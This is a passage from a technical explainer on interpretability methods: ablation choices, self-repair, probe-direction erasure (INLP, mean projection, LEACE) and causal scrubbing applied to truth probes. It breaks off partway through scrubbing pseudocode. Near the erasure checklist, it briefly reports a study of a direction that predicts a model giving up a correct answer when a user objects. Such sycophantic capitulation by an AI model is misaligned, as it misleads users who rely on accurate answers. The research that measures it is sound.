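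In a second task, the model had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, despite a nearer noun of the opposite number. Of five models tested, only Pythia-410M showed a significant own-band advantage under counterfactual ablation, of 1.9 points. Each of three samples had one circuit per band, so there were 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways to assign the band labels. The true assignment gave the largest advantage, for a p-value of 1/216, or 0.005, which rises to 0.023 after correcting for the five models. The advantage fell to 0.2 points under zero ablation and to roughly zero under mean ablation.

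When the researchers compared the methods directly, they found no significant difference between counterfactual and zero ablation (corrected p = 0.56) or between counterfactual and mean ablation (corrected p = 0.093). They point out that a result can be significant under one method and not under another without showing that the methods disagree. For example, suppose one ablation gives an effect of 2.0 points and another gives 1.2, each with a standard error of 0.9. The first effect is 2.2 standard errors from zero, above the usual threshold of about 2, and the second is 1.3, below it. But the difference between them is only 0.8 points. If the errors are independent, its standard error is √(0.9² + 0.9²) = 1.27, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

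### Changes in size that left the conclusions standing

Mean ablation mostly confirmed the zero-ablation results in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. The study tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. It built circuits from whole attention heads and MLPs, and separately from single neurons inside the MLPs. It selected these components with EAP-IG and RelP, two methods that estimate importance from gradients.

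The experiments measured two quantities. *Necessity* is how much more accuracy a task loses from ablating its circuit than from ablating a random set of components of the same size and type, divided by the original accuracy. The *specificity gap* is how many more accuracy points a task loses from ablating its own circuit than from ablating another task's circuit. Mean ablation used each component's average over altered prompts with different answers, computed separately for each token position.

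| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

Both ablations support the same conclusion. Ablating a circuit of heads and MLPs damages other tasks about as much as its own, while neuron circuits are much more specific. Across 180 combinations of model, damaged task and ablated circuit, the accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for heads and MLPs with either selection method. For neurons the correlations were 0.86 and 0.80. (A correlation can't show that the sizes match, since it would still be 1 if one method halved every drop.)

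Some individual results shifted more than the averages did. Under mean ablation, the necessity of the RelP neuron circuits fell from 0.48 to 0.39 in one Llama model and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the other. The specificity gap of the EAP-IG neuron circuits in the base Llama model rose from 19.9 to 32.2 points. These changes affect estimates of how much a model relies on a circuit, but not the conclusion about whether it does.

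Small effects were less stable. For circuits of heads and MLPs, the specificity gap changed sign with the choice of ablation in three of the ten combinations of model and selection method. In Qwen3-4B with RelP, for example, it went from −1.0 to 3.5 points. Calling a circuit specific whenever its gap is above zero would therefore give opposite verdicts on this circuit, although neither number is good evidence of specificity.

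The method used to select components mattered more here than the value used to replace their activations. Under zero ablation, necessity for heads and MLPs was 0.56 with EAP-IG and 0.11 with RelP. Switching to mean ablation changed each figure by only 0.03. The same issue arises in a readout test if the experimenter uses a gradient-based score to decide which components to ablate.

### Changes in the ranking of components

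For a linear probe that reads components directly, the mean squared change in score is v + m² under zero ablation, v under mean ablation and 2v under resample ablation, where m and v are the mean and variance of the component's contribution. Mean and resample ablation therefore always rank components in the same order, but zero ablation can reverse it. Suppose head A has m = 3 and v = 0.5, and head B has m = 0 and v = 2. Zero ablation gives 9.5 for A and 2 for B, so it ranks A higher. Mean ablation gives 0.5 and 2, and resample ablation gives 1 and 4, so both rank B higher.

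The choice of ablation can also determine whether one group of attention heads in a language model appears to matter more than another. *Thinking Sparks!* includes a small pilot that used mean ablation on a distilled reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and measured its score on AMC, a set of competition mathematics problems. Ablating five heads that had entered the model's circuits during reasoning training cut the score from about 60 to about 50, and so did ablating five heads from the original model's circuits. In the main experiments, which used zero ablation, the score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without the heads from reasoning training and to 53.0 without the original model's heads.

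These results are only roughly comparable, because the unablated scores differ and the main experiments removed between about five and ten heads per group. Which group mattered more also depended on the benchmark. On the 2025 problems from AIME, a harder competition, removing the reasoning heads lowered the score more, from 26.6 to 16.6, compared with 23.3 without the original model's heads.

Zero ablation of another group of heads, taken from circuits for trivia questions, reduced the same model's score to 0 on all four benchmarks. These heads may carry essential information, or later layers may rely on a constant offset from them, as in the invented readout with k. Mean ablation would help to tell these apart, but the pilot compared only the other two groups.

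The main experiments used zeros partly because of results like the pilot's. When researchers choose an ablation partly because it separates two groups, the separation is weaker evidence that the groups differ.

Li and Janson had already compared rankings and sizes more systematically in 2024, using GPT-2-small and the *indirect object identification* task. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John". They ablated attention heads and MLPs one at a time and measured the loss gap. For counterfactual ablation, they replaced the names in the prompt with different, randomly chosen names.

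| Ablation | Optimal ablation's loss gap as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

The first column of numbers shows that, for a typical component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, which uses the best constant. Resample ablation did between five and six times as much, and mean ablation three times as much. The excess over optimal ablation measures spoofing, which accounts for 89% of the typical loss gap under zero ablation and 67% under mean ablation.

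A rank correlation is 1 when two methods put the components in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. If the scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.590 means the two methods disagree about which component matters more in roughly 29% of pairs. The figure is about 18% at 0.825 and 13% at 0.907. Zero ablation is the outlier, as the linear formulas would suggest. But the correlations compare each method only with counterfactual ablation, which serves as the standard, so they don't show how well the other methods agree with one another.

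### Other choices that interact with the replacement

The replacement value is only one of six choices in a circuit test, according to Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The others are:

- how finely to divide the network, for example into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate a whole component, one connection or a complete path from input to output
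- which token positions to change
- whether to destroy information in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit itself or everything outside it

One paper compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same set of ablation choices. It also tested three published circuits and found that their scores were highly sensitive to apparently minor changes in method. It concludes that such a score reflects the experimenter's choices as well as the circuit.

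Measured results depend partly on the reference data, which determine what an ablation removes. Miller and colleagues explain that mean ablation and replacement with values from altered prompts remove only the information that varies across the dataset. If every prompt describes two people in a shop, the ablated component can still carry that information. A different dataset would therefore test the circuit on a different task.

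The direction of the test also affects the result. There are two versions, and both measure how closely the output matches the full model's. In the first, the experimenter runs the original prompt and replaces everything outside the circuit with values from an altered prompt, so the original information reaches the output only through the circuit. In the second, the experimenter runs the altered prompt and restores the circuit's original values, which can then also spread through connections outside the circuit.

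The researchers who discovered the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 specified it as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole components. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much this kind of mismatch can change results. In Pythia-1.4B, the core shared by all bands had 12.4% accuracy when they kept only its own connections and 97.4% when they kept every outgoing connection from the same components.

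The effect of the mismatch also depends on the replacement. In the three largest models, zero ablation left at most 0.5% accuracy in the strict version of the test and between 35% and 90% in the looser one. The strict version sets most of a network's connections to zero at once, which takes the network far outside its normal range. A readout test that ablates one head is much milder, so these results are not a reason to expect a similar collapse there.

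### From the model's output to a readout's answer

The size of the differences between ablation methods, when measured on a model's output, does not carry over to a linear probe that reads a component directly. Later layers can amplify an ablation's effect on the output or compensate for it, but no layers lie between the component and the probe. For such a probe, with squared error as the loss, the loss gap under optimal ablation would be 100% of the gap under mean ablation and 50% of the gap under resampling. In GPT-2, the figures were 33.0% and 17.7%.

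For the same kind of probe, zero ablation changes the score from s to s − c, where c is the component's contribution, and mean ablation changes it to s − c + m, where m is the mean of c. These scores differ only by the constant m, so they rank the statements identically and have the same AUC, though accuracy at a fixed threshold can differ.

Suppose zero ablation gives two true statements scores of −0.8 and −1.2, and two false ones −1.9 and −2.5. The probe classifies all four as false, so its accuracy is 50%. If m is 2, mean ablation gives 1.2 and 0.8 for the true statements and 0.1 and −0.5 for the false ones, and accuracy rises to 75%. The AUC is 1 in both cases, because every true statement scores higher than every false one. Reporting only accuracy would make a shift in the threshold look like a difference in information.

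The accuracy of a network damaged by ablation also depends on how many answers are possible. In the copying task, the correct word is scored against the model's whole vocabulary, so a damaged network's accuracy is close to 0%. In the agreement task, it is scored against one other word, and zero ablation left the circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues with 33% to 51% accuracy, at or below chance. A readout such as a truth probe also has two possible answers. If its accuracy falls to 50%, the ablation may have removed the relevant information or pushed all the probe's scores to one side of the threshold.

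A reporter has many layers of its own, so it is more like the models in these studies. But it might ignore unnatural activations rather than break down on them, and answer from the question alone. Stable accuracy would therefore not show that the ablated component was irrelevant to the reporter's usual answers.

Tiwari and colleagues' two lists of features overlapped only slightly, which shows that rankings based on a model's output cannot stand in for rankings based on a readout. The statistical caution still applies. If a probe's failure is statistically significant under one ablation but not under another, that alone does not show that the ablations' effects differ.

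### Which ablations to run and how to read disagreements

A reasonable standard for a readout is to run mean, resample and counterfactual ablation on the same inputs, and to name in advance the one that matches the claim. Choosing after seeing the results makes false positives more likely. With three independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14% (1 − 0.95³), though tests on the same inputs are not independent, so the real figure would usually be lower. Zero ablation is worth adding to check for a constant offset. Optimal ablation is worth the extra computation when the claim is that the readout needs the component.

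For each method, the report should give:

- the accuracy, the AUC and the *agreement rate*, which is the share of inputs on which the readout's answer stays the same
- the reference dataset, the token positions and exactly what the experimenter replaced
- the result of the same ablation on random components of the same type
- a positive control, meaning a case in which the answer ought to change
- a direct test of any difference between methods, input by input

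Bayat Makou and colleagues built a positive control by training small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and recall a memorized pairing when given another. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two tasks relied on different groups of components. In the circuit test, connections specific to one task gave no benefit on the other, so the test could detect real specialization. A simple control for a truth probe is to replace its entire input with the activations from a statement of the opposite truth value. If the probe's verdicts don't change even then, it means little that they stay the same when one head is changed.

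In the table below, a readout "holds" if it keeps its accuracy and "fails" if it loses a substantial part of it.

| Pattern | Likely interpretation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Fails under zero, holds under mean and resample | The readout relies on a constant offset from the component | Compare the AUCs, or refit the threshold |
| Fails under zero and mean, holds under resample | Zero and the mean are values the component never takes | See whether real values cluster away from both |
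| Holds under zero and mean, fails under resample | The readout has another source for the answer but normally follows this component, or conflicting information disrupts it | Separate the draws with the same truth value from those with the opposite one |
| Fails under resample, holds under counterfactual | The readout uses something that the matched inputs share, not the fact under test | Vary the shared features one at a time |
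| Fails under all of them, including optimal | The readout, as it stands, needs information from the component | Check that random components do less damage |
| Holds under all of them | The test found no dependence on this component | Confirm the positive control, then ablate several components together |
| Fails under all of them, and for random components too | The ablation is too disruptive to show anything about this component | Replace less of the network |

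The Paris probe shows why these patterns should be based on many statements rather than one. On "Paris is in France" alone, zero and mean ablation of the head gave opposite verdicts. If we add "Paris is in Japan" and assume that everything except the head still contributes 0.4, zero ablation gives both statements a score of −0.1, so the probe labels both false, while mean ablation gives both 0.1, so it labels both true. Accuracy is 50% and the AUC is 0.5 either way, so both methods show that the probe can't tell the statements apart without the head. Counterfactual ablation swaps the original scores of 1.5 and −1.3, which lowers accuracy to 0% and shows that the verdict depends on the head's output.

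## Choosing where to intervene and checking that the information is gone

The Paris test replaces the whole output of one attention head, but an experimenter can also intervene on a larger or smaller part of the network. The choice of site determines which kind of dependence the test can detect and affects what a negative result means. If the answer doesn't change, the ablation may have removed information that the answer didn't depend on, or the information may still be present in another form.

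### Sites of intervention

The largest site for an intervention is a whole activation, such as the full residual stream at one layer. Replacing the activation that a readout receives tests whether the readout depends on it, but can't show which part matters. Making the same replacement inside the subject model and rerunning the later layers tests whether the model uses the activation. This test is also coarse, because a change in the output shows only that the model uses something at that layer.

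Replacing one component, such as a head or an MLP, tests whether the model depends on pathways through it. Miller and colleagues point out that every later component receives the changed output, so the replacement alters many pathways at once and may have unintended side effects.

The experimenter can also limit the replacement to one token position. In "Paris is in France", an attention head might carry facts about Paris from the first token to the last, where the probe reads. Replacing the activation at "Paris" before that head's layer would change the probe's score, but replacing it after that layer might change nothing, because the information has already moved. A null result at one position therefore applies only to the layer tested.

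An intervention on a single connection is narrower still. If one later MLP receives the head's replaced output while everything else receives the original, any effect must pass through that MLP, which makes this a more specific test of pathway dependence. Researchers can also isolate a complete path from input to output, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing all of them is often impractical.

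The smallest site for an intervention is a direction in activation space, or a subspace made up of several directions. Removing a direction before it reaches the readout tests whether the readout depends on that one feature. To test whether the model itself uses the direction that a probe reads, researchers remove that direction and rerun the later layers.

### The direct path and self-repair

A head can affect a probe in two ways. It directly adds its output to the residual stream that the probe reads, and it also changes what the layers in between compute. To measure the direct path alone, the experimenter replaces the head's term in the sum and leaves the other terms unchanged. In the Paris example, this changes the score by −1.2 − 1.6 = −2.8. To measure all paths, the experimenter reruns the layers between the head and the probe.

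The two measurements can differ a great deal, because later layers often compensate for an ablated component. This is *self-repair*. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it on the model's logit for the correct next token, which is the token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

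For example, if an ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The same subtraction works for a probe's score. Suppose the later layers' contribution rises by 1.5 when the Paris head changes. The score is then 1.5 − 2.8 + 1.5 = 0.2, and the verdict is still "true". An experimenter who looked only at the verdict would conclude that the head didn't matter.

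Self-repair is common in language models. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so a backup like the one in Redwood Research's example can develop without it. Rushing and Nanda then resampled single heads on ordinary text and found self-repair in several families of models. The repair was incomplete on average, but it ranged from almost nothing on some tokens to more than making up for the loss on others.

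*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the indirect object task in GPT-2-small. Three heads normally help to write the correct name to the output. Setting all three to zero reduced the model's margin in favour of the correct name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing those eight at their original outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57. The simple ablation therefore showed a loss of 0.28, about a third of the 0.85 lost when the backup heads could not compensate.

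A dormant backup is easy to miss because it can look exactly like an irrelevant component when examined on its own in the intact model. Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads, then ranked the other heads by how much their individual ablation effects grew. This ranking identified the eight backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard importance score computed on the intact model. Ranking heads by how closely their activity in the intact model tracked that of the three main heads did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.93. Both rankings require already knowing the main heads.

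A transformer rescales the residual stream by its overall size just before computing logits, and this causes some self-repair. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. If the correct token has a logit of 15, removing a direct effect of 0.5 and amplifying the rest by 2% gives 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a loss of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this mechanism. The final rescaling doesn't affect a probe that reads the stream before it, although earlier layers also rescale their inputs.

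Researchers disagree about the rest. One explanation is that dormant backup components switch on after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues instead attribute the effect to the counterweights described earlier, which are active even without an ablation. A component that switches on should stay at its resting level until the signal is weak enough, but straight lines fitted to the responses at three doses predicted those at two intermediate doses with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in their audit. The eight backups studied by Gong and colleagues already contributed 0.57 before the ablation, so as a group they were not fully dormant, but these figures don't settle which explanation is right.

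Under either account, a small total effect is weak evidence that a readout doesn't rely on a component. The experimenter should also report the direct effect and, after a null result, repeat the test while freezing the components that are likely to compensate.

### Projecting out a probe's own direction

The commonest way to test whether a model uses what a probe reads is to remove the probe's direction from the activation and rerun the later layers:

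h′ = h − (h·w)w

Here w is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and h·w is the amount of h that lies along it. The formula sets that amount to zero (setting it to its mean instead would avoid the implicit-bias problem). The probe now necessarily fails because it gives every input the same score, so the informative measurement is the model's accuracy. Researchers usually take a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the model needs the information, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't.

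*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that neither inference is sound, because the projection can leave the information in place. Suppose an activation holds a label y twice, h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first number, so w = (1, 0). The projection gives h′ = (0, y). The original probe no longer works, but a new probe can read y perfectly from the second number. The model fails if its later layers use the first number and is unaffected if they use the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs y, because y is still in the activation.

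Jiang tested this in small four-layer networks of five types, including transformers. The networks had to track a running state: whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones, the product of a series of permutations, or the nesting depth of brackets. After projecting out each probe's direction, Jiang fitted a new probe to the ablated activations, which is the *refit check*. Probe accuracy stayed at 1.000 for the transformer on brackets and went from 0.987 to 0.988 on the bit task for Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer. In 58 of the 60 combinations of task, network and training run, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

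The projection reduced the transformer's accuracy on brackets by close to a third, but no network lost more than 4.9% on the other two tasks. The refit check showed that the information was still there in every task, which rules out the usual conclusions that the models needed the bracket depth and didn't need the other two labels.

Jiang then erased whole subspaces by removing a probe's direction, fitting another probe to what remained, and repeating. On the bit task, removing single directions had done little clear damage to two larger pretrained models, but erasing the subspace removed 0.71 of Pythia-160M's accuracy above chance and 0.89 of Mamba-130M's. Erasing random subspaces of the same size removed less than 0.03.

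This is good evidence that the earlier null results were misleading, but the sizes of the losses are uncertain. The erasure stopped after 256 directions, when only 4 of 16 pretrained runs had reached chance. On the bit task, new probes still averaged 0.538 accuracy in Pythia and 0.635 in Mamba, where guessing gives 0.5. The losses also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia. Finally, 256 directions is a third of the layer, and on the bracket task, erasing even a random subspace of that size caused a loss of 0.418 in Pythia.

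In one run of the small Mamba on the bit task, however, removing 23 directions brought a new probe down to 0.514 without hurting the model's performance. The erasure worked in that run, so the null result shows that the model could do the task without linearly readable information at that layer.

The layer where a probe is most accurate may be the wrong layer to ablate. On brackets, the Pythia-160M probe was most accurate at layer 11, but projecting out a probe's direction reduced performance most at layer 7, by 30.2 percentage points.

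### Why a probe's direction misses information

A theorem in *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explains these results. For a true-or-false label, some linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation for true statements differs from the average for false ones. The theorem holds for convex losses, including the usual loss for fitting probes.

For one direction of the proof, convexity of the loss means that a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss on the class's mean activation. If the two classes have the same mean, the probe gives both means the same score, so it can't do better than a constant prediction.

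Let δ be the difference between the two class means. Projecting out w changes this difference to

δ − (δ·w)w,

which is zero only if w points along δ. A fitted probe usually points elsewhere, because fitting also takes account of correlations among the numbers in h.

For example, let h = (z + n, n), where z is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The signal n is also +1 or −1, independently of z, and is necessary for another of the model's computations. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels n and leaves z. Projecting out the probe's direction gives (n + z/2, n + z/2). The class means still differ, and a refitted probe has an AUC of 0.75.

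### Amnesic probing and three ways to erase

Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced *amnesic probing* in 2021 to test whether a model uses a property such as a word's part of speech. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) describes the method in four steps.

1. Fit a probe to confirm that the activations contain the property.
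2. Erase the property, rerun the model and measure its performance.
3. Erase the same number of random directions and compare the damage.
4. Add the correct labels to the erased activations and see whether performance recovers.

The result depends on the method of erasure. The original study used *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), the repeated procedure that Jiang also used. In the example above, the first round leaves (n + z/2, n + z/2). The second round removes the only direction left and gives (0, 0), so n is erased along with z.

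*Mean projection* takes the difference between each class's mean activation and the mean of all other examples, then projects out these differences together, without fitting any probes. The class means in the example differ only in the first number, so the result is (0, n).

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, first *whitens* the activations, which means transforming them so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. It then projects out the directions that covary with the label, and finally reverses the whitening. For an activation x with mean μ, the result is

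x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where W does the whitening, P keeps only the part that covaries with the label, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. In the example this gives (n, n), which removes z and leaves n untouched in both places. The mean squared change is 1, compared with 2 for mean projection. *LEACE* includes a proof that no other affine method (a linear map plus a constant) can remove all the linear information with a smaller mean squared change.

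Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared the three methods on BERT, an older language model that predicted words with 94.12% accuracy before any erasure. They erased grammatical relations and both fine and coarse part-of-speech labels. The table shows accuracy after erasing each property and after erasing the same number of random directions.

| Method | Grammatical relations | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
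|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74% / 4.67% | 14.6% / 4.86% | 72.95% / 90.21% |
| Mean projection | 79.49% / 93.98% | 65.39% / 93.85% | 86.87% / 94.05% |
| LEACE | 86.82% / 93.71% | 70.96% / 94.01% | 90.18% / 93.95% |

For the first two properties, INLP did less damage than random erasure, so its results can't show whether BERT uses them. It had made 779 and 765 projections in a space of only 768 dimensions. The other methods removed 41 and 45 directions, and with them, erasing the property always did more damage than erasing random directions. By contrast, the original study had found that INLP did more damage than random erasure for fine part of speech, with accuracy falling to 12.31% after erasing the property and 56.47% after random erasure. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference largely to chance factors that affect how many rounds INLP needs.

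The choice of eraser also changes the size of the effect. Erasing fine-grained part-of-speech information lowered performance by 79.5 percentage points under INLP, 28.7 under mean projection and 23.2 under LEACE. The choice can even change the layer where the effect appears largest. In another BERT experiment, reported in *LEACE*, INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. INLP removed 360 dimensions and LEACE removed 17.

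The recovery step gives weaker evidence. Adding back fine part-of-speech labels raised accuracy to 92.23% after INLP and to about 96.8% after the other two methods. Because 96.8% is above the original 94.12%, the labels added more accuracy than the erasure had removed, so they could have hidden some collateral damage.

Later layers can also recover a property erased at one layer from other token positions. *Concept scrubbing*, which is unrelated to causal scrubbing, applies LEACE at every layer in turn. In LLaMA 7B, scrubbing part of speech raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. A cruder eraser that ignored correlations between features raised the loss to 3.24, which would have made the model's reliance on part of speech look almost two and a half times as large.

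### What linear erasure leaves behind

All three methods target information that a linear probe can read. Suppose h = (a, b), where a and b are each +1 or −1 at random, and a statement is true when a × b = 1. True and false statements both have a mean activation of (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing and every linear probe fails. But a reporter or a later layer of the subject model could still learn to multiply a and b, which gives the right answer every time.

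Training a small neural network as a probe on the erased activations would catch only some of these cases, because methods that block one kind of nonlinear probe have failed to block others. The LEACE paper conjectures that there is no tractable way to hide a concept from every possible probe without badly damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

Linear information can survive within subgroups too. Suppose that 80% of true statements use familiar wording, compared with 20% of false ones, and that a feature has these values after erasure:

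| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Unfamiliar wording | 0.6 | 0.0 |

The feature's mean is −0.2 for both true and false statements, so the erasure has met its target. But among statements with equally familiar wording, the feature separates true from false perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of leakage after LEACE in all four vision models tested on pairs of facial attributes.

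### A checklist for erasure tests

1. **Read and write the same tensor.** The probe and the intervention must use exactly the same activation. Some software returns the last layer's activations after normalization, while an intervention there changes them before it. In Mamba, Jiang found that one easily confused pair of tensors differed by 31% in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end.

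2. **Refit the probe, and score it on new data.** He and colleagues note that after LEACE, a fully fitted linear probe has an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, whatever remains in other data. The refit check therefore needs held-out examples. It should also include a nonlinear probe, and separate scores for any subgroups that correlate with the label.

3. **Compare with random subspaces of matched size and variance.** Removing many directions does damage whatever they contain, and so might removing a few that carry much of the activation's variance. For single directions, Jiang used random ones whose variance was within 20% of the probe's, and they cost at most 0.004 of accuracy above chance. A probe's direction can also carry too little variance to test. In the pretrained Mamba on the bit task it carried no more than a random direction, so a null result there meant little.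 Jiang disregards single-direction results when the ratio is below three.

4. **Run a negative control.** The same procedure should do nothing when applied to a direction that failed validation. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction that predicts when a model will give up a correct answer because a user objects. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the direction had an AUC of 0.778 on held-out questions, ablating it at every layer reduced such reversals by 4.8 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 8.3). Ablating a direction that had failed validation in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reduced them by 2.1 points, with an interval that included zero. The two intervals overlap, and the control used a different model. A direction fitted to shuffled labels in the same model would be a closer control.

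## Running causal scrubbing on a readout, step by step

The tests described so far replace one component or erase one property. But a claim about how a readout reaches its answers usually has several parts, such as that one component supplies a fact, another supplies a second fact, the readout combines them in a certain way, and the rest of the network is irrelevant. Redwood Research's method, *causal scrubbing*, tests all the parts together. The experimenter writes the claim as a diagram, works out every activation swap that should make no difference if the claim is true, and makes them all in a single run. If performance changes, some part of the claim is wrong. Each swap uses activations from another real input, for the same reasons as in resample ablation.

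### Writing the hypothesis

This example uses an invented truth probe for statements about cities and countries. Two features determine whether such a statement is true. The *association* a is 1 if the city and the country belong together and 0 if they don't. The *negation* n is 1 if the statement contains "not" and 0 if it doesn't. The truth value t equals a in a plain statement and 1 − a in a negated one.

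| Statement | a | n | t | Share of dataset | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 0 | 1 | 40% | True |
| Paris is in Japan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% | False |
| Paris is not in Japan | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10% | False |
| Paris is not in France | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10% | True |

Half of the statements are true and half are false, with 20% of each group negated. The probe ignores the word "not" and reports a, so it is right on every plain statement and wrong on every negated one. This makes it 80% accurate. The experimenter knows only this accuracy and wants to find out how the probe produces its answers.

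A hypothesis for causal scrubbing has three parts, which Redwood Research writes as (G, I, c).

- G is the *computation graph* of the real system. Each node is a computation, and arrows show which results feed into it. For a readout, G runs from the statement through the subject model and the readout to a scorer, which compares the answer with the correct label. The label is part of each example and reaches the scorer by its own route.
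- I is the *interpretation graph*, a much smaller diagram of the computation that the experimenter thinks the system carries out. Its nodes compute features that people can understand, such as a, n and t.
- c is the mapping, which pairs each node of I with a different node of G. Wherever I has an arrow between two nodes, G must have one between their counterparts. The two input nodes correspond, and so do the two output nodes.

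Suppose component A in the subject model carries the association, component N carries the negation, and the probe reads both directly. Under the hypothesis "only the association matters", node a and the label feed the final node of I, and c pairs a with A. G also has an arrow from N to the final node, but I has no counterpart for it. Leaving a node or an arrow out of I amounts to claiming that it is irrelevant.

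One node of G can cover a lot of computation. Redwood Research tested its method on a small transformer that checks whether a string of brackets is balanced. In one of the graphs it used, the node for a late attention head included everything in the earlier layers that contributed to that head's output, and a single node held all the contributions the hypothesis treated as irrelevant.

The mapping doesn't specify how a component encodes its feature. Causal scrubbing checks only that examples with the same value of a are interchangeable at A. The result would be the same if the node in I computed "the city and country don't belong together", because that feature sorts the examples into the same two groups.

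The number of groups matters. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a bracket-counting circuit in which one node takes three meaningful values, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. A hypothesis that this node only distinguishes text inside a list from text outside one would allow swaps between the two kinds of list, and the circuit would make mistakes.

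An interpretation graph can also describe the readout correctly when the graph's own answers are false. If I outputs a as the answer, it gets every negated statement wrong, so the hypothesis implies that the readout should get those statements wrong too.

### Redrawing the network

The experimenter may redraw G in any way that preserves its output on every example in the dataset. Redwood Research describes several common ways to do this. If other parts of the network use one component for two purposes, the experimenter can split it into two nodes. If several components compute the same feature, the experimenter can merge them into one node, so that their activations always come from the same example, or keep them separate and repeat the feature in I, so that their activations can come from different examples.

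Testing a claim about a direction requires splitting a vector. Let u be a direction of length 1. Any activation h is the sum of the part that lies along u and a remainder:

h = (h·u)u + [h − (h·u)u]

The experimenter draws the part of the activation h along the direction u and the remainder as two nodes, and claims that only the part along u matters. For example, if h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), the part along u is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 4). If another example has the activation (−3, 7), swapping in its remainder, (0, 7), gives (3, 7).

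With a linear probe, this claim is trivially true if u points along the probe's weights, because the remainder then adds nothing to the score and swapping it can't change the answer. The claim can fail only if u comes from somewhere other than the probe's weights, the readout is a reporter, or further layers lie between the split and the readout.

A similar split tests a formula for an activation. Let φ(x) be the activation that the formula predicts for input x. Then

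h = φ(x) + [h − φ(x)],

and the claim is that only φ(x) matters. If the formula is poor, the error term in brackets contains information that the readout needs, and swapping it does damage.

This split is especially useful for continuous features. Causal scrubbing swaps relevant activations only between examples with exactly the same feature value, and on a continuous scale there may be no such pairs. The error term can still come from any example, so the hypothesis can still fail the test. Redwood Research used this split for a head that it hypothesized encoded the proportion of open brackets in a string. It also experimented with a more general version of causal scrubbing that allows swaps between nearly equal values, but had not resolved several conceptual problems with it.

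Because G can be redrawn freely, a lookup table that lists the correct output for every example also counts as equal to the original system, although it describes nothing inside the network. Redwood Research accepts this, since the method is meant to check explanations, not to generate them or guarantee that they are informative. Anyone who reports a score should therefore also show the redrawn graph.

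### The two kinds of swap

Each run starts from a *reference* example, drawn at random. The algorithm works backwards from the output node towards the input. At each node, it makes one of two swaps for each part of the network that feeds into that node.

- If the hypothesis gives the part a feature, its activation comes from a random example that has the same value of that feature as the reference.
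- If the hypothesis leaves the part out, its activation comes from any example in the dataset.

These rules correspond to two conditions that Gao and colleagues state for their own circuits. Node values that supposedly mean the same thing must be interchangeable, and the circuit must still work when a supposedly irrelevant node takes any of its normal values. Their circuits did not fully meet either condition. In early experiments, the second condition alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

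In plain pseudocode, the procedure is:

```
scrub(node, reference):
    if node is the input node:
        return reference
    pick one random example for all irrelevant parts
    for each part of G that feeds this node's counterpart:
        if the part has a counterpart in I:
            pick a random partner that has the same value
                as the reference at that counterpart
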